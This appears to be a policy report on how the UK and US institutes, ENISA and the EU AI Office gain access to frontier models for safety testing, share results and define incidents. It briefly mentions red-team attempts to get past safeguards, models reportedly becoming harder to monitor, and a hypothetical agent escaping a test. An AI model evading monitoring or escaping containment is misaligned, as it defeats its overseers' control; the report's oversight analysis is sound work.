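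The timing of access matters as much as legal force. Agreements usually give access to a model before release, when the company can still change it easily. The AI Office's legal powers are clearest after the company has placed the model on the EU market, when customers are already using it.

### Access by agreement

The Indian Express reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements with the major developers and receives models before deployment. The American centre has similar agreements. This is pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before a company offers it to customers. The institute learns early what the next models can do, and the company can fix the flaws testers find before anyone exploits them.

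How much a tester learns depends on which version of a model it gets. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners can use it. Any customer can test how well Fable 5's safeguards work, but will learn little about what the model could do for a hacker who bypassed them. To find that out, a tester needs Mythos 5, which only Anthropic can provide.

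An institute can lose access to a company's models without anyone cancelling the agreement or announcing a change. The company can leave a version out of what it shares, or its own government can ask it to wait before sharing. Both seem to have happened to the British institute in September 2026.

### Access by law

The AI Act's procedure can start with a notification and go on to an information request, an evaluation, corrective measures and a fine. The Commission can skip steps, and it can fine a company for obstructing an early step. The Commission publishes the Act's current text article by article, with the amendments made up to 27 July 2026.

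Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall while the company is still training the model. Notification does not give the AI Office access to the model. The company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate further models as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as their capabilities, number of users and access to tools, as the European Commission explains. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a review only after six months and must give new reasons.

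Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these rules. National market surveillance authorities, which check AI products in each member state, can ask it to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. The Commission published a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) two days before its powers began.

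The scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office, can send the office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, it can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and a majority of the panel's members must support it (31 if every seat is filled). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel cannot demand anything from a company directly, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

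An information request under Article 91 can cover the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold technical dialogues with the provider first, as it has done since August 2025. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

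Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to judge whether the provider complies, if the answers to an information request were insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel, and it does not have to request information first. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

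The Commission set out the practical details in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. When the Commission demands access, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can ask for the connection that ordinary customers use, the source code, or the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour). It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not hamper the test with technical restrictions.

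The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs of the testers' activity, because the company could use them to read the testers' prompts and work out what they were looking for. A national institute would have to negotiate each of these points.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can find them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule the expert out. A ban would probably exclude many of the people who know these models best, since much of that knowledge comes from working with the companies. The provider can object to an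 expert if it gives reasons.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request corrective measures under Article 93:

- It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright, training summaries and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
- If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk.
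- It can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first item omits Article 55, although that article contains the duties to test the most capable models and reduce their risks. If a provider skips its own safety tests, the Commission cannot use that item to make it run them. The Commission would have to evaluate the model itself, restrict it or fine the provider. The omission may matter little in practice, because the Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55. During talks, a provider can also offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

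The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it sees a breach on first examination. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the articles of the Act that the regulation is based on do not mention interim measures.

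Article 101 allows a fine if a provider, intentionally or through negligence, did any of the following:

- broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignored an information request or answered it misleadingly
- failed to carry out a requested measure
- did not give the Commission access for an evaluation

The Commission calculates the 3 percent ceiling from worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, and the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

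These powers apply to companies based anywhere, but they cover only models on the EU market because the Act exempts research and development, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Other provisions suggest that the Commission has some authority before a model reaches the market. A company may have to notify the Commission during training, and the Commission can stop a release with an interim measure. It is unclear whether the AI Office could demand to test a finished but unreleased model, so pre-release testing in the EU still depends largely on the company's consent.

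### The disputes of 2026

The arguments over access began with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release to the public. Anthropic considered it better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations had access and that the British institute was the only one outside the US.

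The EU wanted access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to ask for it, according to Clubic, a French technology site. Anthropic made an offer at a meeting in San Francisco late that month, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June.

The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of the access, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Info.sk adds that one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. A company can ask for something in return when it opens a model voluntarily, but not if the Commission demands access under Article 92.

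The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and Fable. It later eased the restrictions, but it remained uncertain whether foreign institutions could use Mythos. In July the Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity that offered mostly recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

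In September several decisions came close together:

- **1 September:** Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. It had not given the British institute the model to test beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
- **3 September:** OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The British institute tested the model, as The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes, and ENISA received it about a week after the launch.
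- **10 September:** The Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A spokesperson said that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1.
- **22 September:** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- **24 September:** Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them.

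ENISA waited about a week for Astra but five months for a Mythos model, counting from Anthropic's first announcement. Anthropic may have been less reluctant than this difference suggests, because US restrictions had applied to its models during the talks and it was offering Mythos only to selected partners. The New Indian Express reports that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models before the Commission announced its access to Mythos 5. ENISA may therefore already have had a working arrangement with OpenAI.

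*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, called it a change of policy. Both descriptions could be right if the US had always expected to see new models first but had not previously asked companies to hold them back from the British.

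When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. This suggests that the government had a say in who received the model, but Anthropic has not explained why it left out the British institute. It declined to comment to Politico on the White House's request, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the British institute's exclusion the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The reported request supports a weaker conclusion, because it was for a delay and did not rule out British tests after the American review.

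The British government played down the dispute, saying in a statement that the institute was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement is good evidence that the institute still gets new American models. It is weaker evidence about the companies in the dispute, because Google was not among those the White House had reportedly asked to wait, and Narayan did not list all the models under test. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation,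 but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, but it could not make an American company break a US export ban. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain's regulation of online speech had put American companies off. That explanation fits the facts poorly, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US. The Next Web cautioned that withholding one model might be a one-off decision and that the next launch would better show whether it was part of a wider policy. The White House's request, which became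 public afterwards, makes a wider policy more likely.

### Whether the EU used a legal power

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access to a model, while Article 55 sets out what providers themselves must do. Clubic was therefore wrong to describe Article 55 as giving regulators the power to examine models directly when it called ENISA's access to Mythos 5 one of the article's first practical applications.

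There is also no public sign that the Commission used Article 92 to get ENISA access. Anthropic made its offer about two months before the power took effect. A formal demand would have required the AI Office to consult the Board, and the Commission to issue a decision with a deadline and a warning about fines. The Commission has announced neither step, and it attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. On the available evidence, the EU used no power under the AI Act, and ENISA tested Mythos 5 by agreement, as the British institute had tested Mythos Preview.

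The Act may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic provided access less than six weeks after the Commission's powers began, and the Commission had announced that it would request models where necessary. But the US had also eased its restrictions, which could explain the timing equally well. Clubic notes that the Commission did not say whether political pressure was decisive.

A legal demand for Mythos 5 would have raised the question of whether the model was on the EU market, since Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The Commission could have argued that Mythos and Fable are the same model and that selling Fable in the EU brings both under the Act. Anthropic might have replied that Mythos was a separate product, or that US restrictions prevented it from handing the model over. By negotiating, both sides avoided settling these points.

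ENISA's job is to strengthen Europe's cybersecurity, so it may test Mythos mainly to learn what attackers could soon do. The AI Office needs to know whether Anthropic is meeting its legal duties. One set of tests could serve both purposes, but only if ENISA's results reach the AI Office in a form it can use.

### Building the capacity to test

The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without people who know how to examine them. The AI Office's small safety unit has to follow several companies that each release new models every few months, so the Office has hired outside help. IT Pro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes a group of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, the measurement laboratory that is also part of France's INESIA. The group will study how advanced AI could assist hackers, build tests for these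 abilities and devise ways to check whether companies comply. It will also carry out technical assessments when the AI Office asks for them.

LNE therefore works both for a national institute without powers over companies and for the EU body that enforces the law. This could save work, because LNE can use what it learns about test design in both roles. But if the Commission appoints LNE to evaluate a model, LNE must keep what it sees confidential and cannot simply pass it to its French partners. Companies may also tell INESIA less if they fear that the AI Office will hear about it.

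The consulting firms' independence is more directly in question, because firms that help businesses adopt AI may have contracts with the companies whose models they test. If the Commission appoints them as experts under Article 92, it will have to consider any such contracts. It is less clear how far these rules apply when the group builds test methods without examining a particular provider's model.

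IT Pro suggests that the group's work could lead to compulsory technical audits before companies release powerful models in the EU. The Act does not currently provide for such audits or for a general system of approval before release. It requires providers to evaluate their own models and lets the AI Office step in under the conditions of Article 92. The group's methods could still influence companies early on, because a provider that knows how the AI Office will test its model has a reason to run the same tests first.

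Information requests need far fewer people than evaluations. A small team can send dozens of letters, as the Commission did in late August, while testing a single model may take weeks. For the next year or two, the AI Office will probably request information from many companies but test few models directly. Unsatisfactory answers to the August requests about safety and outside evaluation would also give the AI Office grounds for a compliance evaluation.

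*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the laboratories of the leading AI companies. These teams could watch a model develop instead of waiting for its release. Article 92 already allows the Commission to demand the same access as employees have, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose. A permanent team would probably need either the company's consent or a change in the law. In September Anthropic promised to accept outside evaluators inside the company, which shows that the idea is possible. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can also replace them, and it would have less control over a team from the EU.

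Martino Lena argues that access alone will not be enough, because companies make many judgements that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This may overstate the model's abilities, but it is more cautious for a safety test than counting refusals as failures, which may hide abilities the model has. An official who saw only the final score would not know about this choice, and could easily misread a comparison with a company that counted refusals as failures. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where such judgements arise, and wants companies to explain what they decided in each case.

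### One model in three markets

Suppose an American company is training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in the US, the UK and the EU. Training takes 90 days at a steady pace, and the company will release the model 60 days after training ends. All the periods in this example are invented.

Training the model will take three times the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the model will pass the threshold on day 30. The company knows this from its own plans, so its two weeks to notify the Commission begin no later than the first day of training. It should notify the Commission by about day 15, rather than waiting until day 44, two weeks after the model passes the threshold.

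The American and British institutes can test the finished model during the 60 days before release, if the company agrees. If they work in parallel, each could have the full 60 days. If the company follows the White House's request and the American review takes 40 days, the British institute will have the remaining 20. That may be enough time to repeat standard tests but probably not to look for new ways around the safeguards, which takes longer and benefits most from a fresh team.

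The AI Office can also ask the company for early access and discuss the company's test results with it. It can use its full powers once the model goes on sale. Suppose it sends an information request on release day and gives the company four weeks to answer. It finds the answers insufficient and takes two weeks to consult the Board and prepare a demand for access. The company takes two more weeks to provide access, and the tests take six. The AI Office would have its results 14 weeks after release. If it had grounds to investigate a systemic risk, it could skip the information request and have them in ten weeks.

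| Body | When it can test | Basis | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Before or after release | Agreement | No fine |
| UK institute | Before or after release, perhaps only after the US review | Agreement | No fine |
| Other national institutes, such as INESIA | Before or after release | Agreement | No fine |
| ENISA | Before or after release | Agreement | No fine |
| AI Office and its appointed experts | Before release by agreement, after release by legal demand | Agreement or Article 92 | A fine of up to €600 million |

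Tests of a model's hacking ability would overlap most. The company has to assess this risk itself, and the American centre, the British institute, ENISA and the AI Office's contractors might each test for it again. Tests for help with biological weapons would probably involve fewer bodies, since ENISA deals only with cybersecurity. Only the AI Office would check whether the company's copyright policy and training data summary comply with the Act.

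The maximum fine would be €600 million, which is 3% of the company's €20 billion turnover. The alternative ceiling of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The calculation uses worldwide turnover, so selling little in the EU would not lower the maximum. The same limit applies whether the company refuses access, misleads the Commission or breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. The Commission would have to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and might set a much lower fine.

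Losing the EU market could cost the company more than a fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of its turnover, withdrawing all its models would cost it €4 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine. Withdrawing only the new model would cost less, particularly if customers kept using an older one.

The company could also delay the model's release in the EU. The American and British institutes might then have tested the model while the AI Office still had no clear right to test it. The AI Office would have to ask the company for access, or ask the two institutes what they had found.

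## Passing test results from one body to another

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that European authorities still had very little insight into Mythos Preview after the British institute had tested it. The testers who knew most about the model's hacking ability worked for a government that could not enforce the AI Act, and the officials preparing to enforce it had to ask Anthropic. The institute and the AI Office both belong to the Network, but nothing in the Network's published work gives one member a right to see another's results.

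### Why a finding stays where it is

An institute that tests an unreleased model learns company secrets, such as what the model can do, how its safeguards work and when it will go on sale. What the institute may pass on depends on its agreement with the company, and sending a report to Brussels against the company's wishes might break it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute relies on the goodwill of developers, so it has reason to be cautious even when its agreement allows sharing.

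Trade secrets can also slow down a regulator with legal powers. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that companies could obstruct or delay enforcement of the AI Act by calling information confidential. This is less of a problem now that the European Commission can fine a company for withholding information about a general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2026 rules also let it set a deadline for a company to justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and treat the material as not confidential if the company misses the deadline. But these rules apply only to documents in the Commission's own proceedings, so they don't cover a report held in London.

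National security restrictions are harder to overcome, because the company cannot waive them. A report on how a model helps with hacking or biological weapons may contain information that would help an attacker, or draw on secret intelligence about what attackers already know. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The AI Office is outside Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Governments normally need the consent of the country that supplied a secret to pass it on, so if a British test drew on American intelligence, the US could stop the UK from sharing the result with the AI Office.

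A company must also consider how a regulator might use what it tells an institute. Suppose it shows the institute internal notes about a weak safeguard so they can fix it together. If the notes reach the AI Office, they may show that the company knew about the weakness, and the Act allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches. The company's lawyers might well advise it to share less next time. A company that fixes the weakness promptly has less to fear, because the notes then also show that it was reducing a risk, as the Act requires.

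### What Article 78 permits

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep confidential what they learn in doing so. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains this duty in the Act's preamble and lists the interests it protects, including trade secrets, national security, classified information and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings.

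The article also allows the Commission and the member states to share confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements. The AI Office could therefore send a confidential test report to the British institute only if the institute counted as a regulatory authority and a suitable arrangement existed.

The UK AI Security Institute probably does not count as a regulatory authority. The term ordinarily means a body that makes or enforces binding rules, and the institute does neither. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of a government department that facilitates research.

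A company that wanted to stop the Commission from sharing its secrets with the institute would have a good case in court, because the Act uses the term "regulatory authorities" where it could have used "public authorities". The Commission's best counterargument is that the institute is part of a ministry, and ministries make rules, so the ministry could count as the regulatory authority and the institute as its technical staff. The Commission could also argue that a government office bound by official secrecy protects a company's secrets as well as a regulator would. It is similarly doubtful whether the American centre and Singapore's institute qualify, since neither regulates AI companies.

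There is also no public sign of a suitable arrangement with the UK. The EU and the UK agreed on rules for exchanging classified information alongside their 2020 trade deal, but those rules protect government secrets and don't cover most company secrets. At a summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides announced a Digital Partnership that "could cover" AI security and safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet* reports that they plan to launch it in early 2027 and that their joint statement covers it in only one paragraph. The partnership could include a confidentiality arrangement, but nobody has promised one.

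The AI Office already has an arrangement with Singapore's institute. According to EU Reporter, Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission executive vice-president, described it as a way to share knowledge. The two sides can do that without exchanging confidential files, so the arrangement is only weak evidence that the Commission regards a research institute as a regulatory authority.

Article 78 limits what the AI Office may send out. A British official may still send the Office a finding if British law and the institute's agreement with the company allow it, and the Office would have to protect any company secrets in the finding. But the institute has less reason to share its findings if the Office cannot lawfully send confidential results back.

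The company can solve much of this by consenting, because it owns the trade secrets. Published methods and general statistics need no exception.

### What a body can share

A body that wants to help another can choose how much detail to send about its test results. The table lists four levels of detail.

| What it shares | What the recipient can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Method: tasks, settings and scoring rule | Run the same test on any model it can access | If the tasks leak, companies may train models on them, and some tasks are dangerous in themselves |
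| Summary: the main finding and its margin of error | Decide whether to investigate and what to ask the company | The recipient cannot check the finding and may read too much into it |
| Full result: every score, with the model version and settings | Compare the result with its own and look for weak points in the test | The report may expose company secrets and show attackers where a model is weak |
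| Raw transcripts: everything the testers and the model wrote | Grade the answers again and look for bugs or cheating | The transcripts may contain working attacks and harmful answers |

Summaries are the easiest to publish, but they may leave out what a regulator most needs. The British institute has published results for 22 models without naming them, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get past safeguards and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model proved vulnerable. The AI Office can conclude from these results that weak safeguards are common, but it cannot tell which companies to contact.

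The institutes could safely exchange transcripts in 2024 to explain why their maths scores differed, because the problems were harmless. Sharing transcripts of a biological weapons test would be harder. The recipient would need secure computers and staff with security clearance, and every additional copy would increase the risk of a leak.

An institute's test method is probably the most useful thing it can give the AI Office, because the Office can demand access to a model and run the test itself. Another national institute may need the full result, since it cannot count on getting access to the model.

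Existing agreements mostly cover methods and general knowledge. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and information on what the most advanced models can do, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In November, Britain and Norway committed to explore sharing good testing practice and knowledge of risks, as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* records. The older British agreement with the US went further by including joint tests and shared access to models, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

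### Accepting another body's result

Mutual recognition means that one body accepts another's test result without repeating the test. *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's AI website that draws on work by the think tank The Future Society, argues for it mainly because a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all the others. This would spare developers repeated tests and save the institutes money. The saving could be large for small institutes, which cannot test every new model themselves.

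For recognition to work, the bodies would need to meet several conditions:

- **The same model version.** RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model, the trained network itself, from a system built around it. A test of safeguards may depend on filters that belong to the system, and a company can change those without retraining the model. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out, so an outsider could not safely apply ENISA's result to another version.
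- **Comparable access.** A team that can inspect a model's weights may find flaws that a team with an ordinary customer connection would miss.
- **A known method.** The recipient needs the settings and the scoring rule. It also has to accept the tester's judgement, because, as Martino Lena argues, better science cannot by itself settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation.
- **A competent tester.** Someone has to decide which laboratories are good enough. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford brief on cooperation between the AI Office and the British institute, suggests that the two develop consistent ways to accredit those who design evaluations.
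- **A procedure for challenge.** The company and the recipient both need a way to point out an error and have the tester correct it, and every body that relied on the result must then hear of the correction.

The strongest objection to mutual recognition is that it spreads one tester's errors. In 2024, a software fault made Singapore's maths score for the model too low, and the members found the error because three institutes had run the same test. If Singapore had tested the model alone and the other members had recognised its result, all of them would have adopted the wrong score.

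A testing body can more safely rely on another body's report of a flaw than on its report of a clean result. Another team can check a reported flaw by repeating the test, often in a few days. A clean result means only that one team found nothing with the methods it used. Even if a safeguard holds in all 200 attempts, its true failure rate on such attempts could still be as high as roughly 1.5 percent (3 ÷ 200). A body could therefore accept another's finding of a flaw as a reason to act, while continuing to test models that others have passed.

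Partners may also stop sharing. *Safer together* warns that institutes that rely too much on one another in critical areas could suffer serious harm if political shifts or diplomatic tensions end their cooperation. The American centre stopped publishing assessments in June 2026, and any institute that had given up its own tests to rely on them would have had to rebuild its team.

*Looking ahead* lists mutual recognition as an area where the AI Office and the British institute could collaborate, but keeps tests that need sensitive information or model access separate. It also suggests that the two bodies interpret results independently where methods are uncertain. This division is sensible, but it excludes many of the tests that would be most expensive to repeat. Neither side has announced an agreement to recognise the other's results. The British agreement with Canada has a more modest goal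 of shared standards that would allow recognition of good security practices.

### What an enforcement decision needs

A research finding describes how a model behaved in a test, but to fine a provider, the Commission has to prove that the provider broke a duty. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so a provider has not necessarily broken the Act if its model's safeguards sometimes fail. The Commission would have to connect the finding to the model on the EU market and show that the provider's measures fell short and that it acted intentionally or negligently. An institute can usually publish useful research without doing any of this.

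The provider also has the right to be heard, and it needs to see the evidence to use that right effectively. Under the European Commission's rules, a provider facing a fine gets every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they may not show it to the provider's own staff. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances, if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its importance for the defence.

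An institute that volunteers documents for fine proceedings agrees to this kind of disclosure. If it sends transcripts, the provider's experts may learn how it tests, and a security service may object to that even if the experts keep it confidential. The rules exclude confidential information and correspondence of "other competent authorities" from the provider's right of access. A foreign institute might claim this protection, but it is unclear whether it would count as a competent authority. The Commission may in any case disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

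Evidence is weak if nobody can examine it. If the provider says the grader misread the answers and the institute refuses to release the transcripts, the Commission cannot easily reply. It would do better to rerun the test and rely on its own records.

The Commission needs less proof for an interim measure, because an apparent breach is enough if the risk is urgent. The industry association CCIA Europe objected to this power in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), arguing that the draft rules went beyond the AI Act and gave providers no right to be heard before an order. The final rules kept the power and added no specific right to a hearing. A foreign finding could therefore have the most influence on interim measures, but these would also give a provider its best chance of a successful challenge.

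### Thirty failures in 200 attempts

Suppose an institute outside the EU tests a model 30 days before its release and finds that the safeguards against misuse fail in 30 of 200 attempts. The estimated failure rate is 15 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.15 ± 0.049,

or about 10 to 20 percent. This is serious for a safeguard against dangerous misuse. If attempts succeed independently, someone who tries five times has a 56 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.85⁵).

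The interval is too narrow if repeated attempts at the same request tend to turn out alike. Suppose the testers used 20 different requests ten times each, and results for the same request had a correlation of 0.3. The 200 attempts would then give only about as much information as 54 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the interval would widen to about 5 to 25 percent. A reader who sees only "30 of 200" can't tell which interval applies. The AI Office also can't learn from any interval whether the requests resemble what real attackers would try, or whether the company has since changed the safeguards.

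The table shows when the AI Office could learn of the finding or obtain its own result. Day 0 is the release, and all the periods are invented.

| Route | When | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the Office | Day −25 | Strong on what it admits, but it may leave things out |
| The institute sends a summary with the company's consent | Day −15 | A good reason to ask questions, but weak proof |
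| The institute publishes the finding | Day 0 | The same, and weaker if it leaves out the model's name |
| The Office requests all outside test reports | Day 28 | Strong, because a misleading answer can bring a fine |
| The scientific panel studies the published finding and sends an alert | Day 30 | Independent expert reasons for an evaluation, but no new test |
| The Office tests the model | Day 70 to 98 | Strongest, because it controls the test and keeps the records |

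The company's own report and the institute's summary both arrive before the release, when the flaw is easiest to fix. The Office could discuss the problem with the company and ask what it plans to do. The Office would struggle to justify an interim measure on the summary alone, because a 15 percent failure rate in one test does not show that the company broke the law. Evidence that the company knew of the flaw and planned to release the model without fixing it would make the case much stronger.

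If neither the company nor the institute volunteers a test result, the Office can still request it without knowing that the test took place, by asking every provider for all outside evaluations of a model. Some of its first requests in August 2026 concerned outside evaluation. It also follows up on public reports. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

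A company might reply that its agreement with the institute forbids it to hand over the report. A private agreement is a weak reason to refuse a legal request, but British secrecy law might be a stronger one. The Office could then ask for the company's own records of the flaw and how it was fixed, which may be enough without the institute's report.

An alert from the scientific panel would let the Office skip the information request, but the panel first has to find time to study the published result and agree on an alert.

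An evaluation takes longest, 10 to 14 weeks under the previous section's assumptions, and would finish even later if it began only after the panel's alert. During those weeks, customers would be using a model that a foreign government had already found unsafe in one respect.

Suppose the Office repeats the test with the institute's method and sees 24 failures in 200 attempts, or 12 percent. If the attempts are independent, chance could easily explain the difference of three points, so the two results support each other and the Commission can rely on its own. If the Office sees only 6 failures, or 3 percent, chance is an unlikely explanation. The company has probably repaired the safeguard, or the two tests differed in some way that the Office has missed. The Office should then ask for the company's record of changes and check the settings with the institute before closing the case.

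## Reporting and investigating serious incidents

Unlike a controlled test, an incident often affects someone who never agreed to use the model. The company behind the model may hold the only good records of what went wrong, and it has less reason to share these records than test results, because reporting an accident raises questions about blame. The EU's legal reporting duty, the OECD's news-based database and the institutes' voluntary contacts with companies each cover different incidents.

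### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
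- harm to property, communities or the environment

An incident is serious if it causes death or serious harm. A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Perset and Aranda's definition is similar because they aligned it with the draft of the Act. But the Act has no category for hazards, leaves out harm to communities, and sets no minimum severity for a breach of fundamental rights law.

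| Event | OECD | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A medical assistant recommends a fatal dose and the patient dies | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| An agent gets out of a test, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone's systems | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
| A faulty booking agent costs a small hotel €2,000 | Incident | Not a serious incident |
| An AI system cuts off a town's power for ten minutes | Incident | Not a serious incident, because the disruption is reversible |
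| AI-generated rumours cause lasting hostility between two neighbourhoods, but nobody is hurt | Possibly a serious incident, as harm to a community | Probably not a serious incident |
| A recruitment system illegally rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity | Incident, and serious if the violation is serious | Serious incident on a literal reading |

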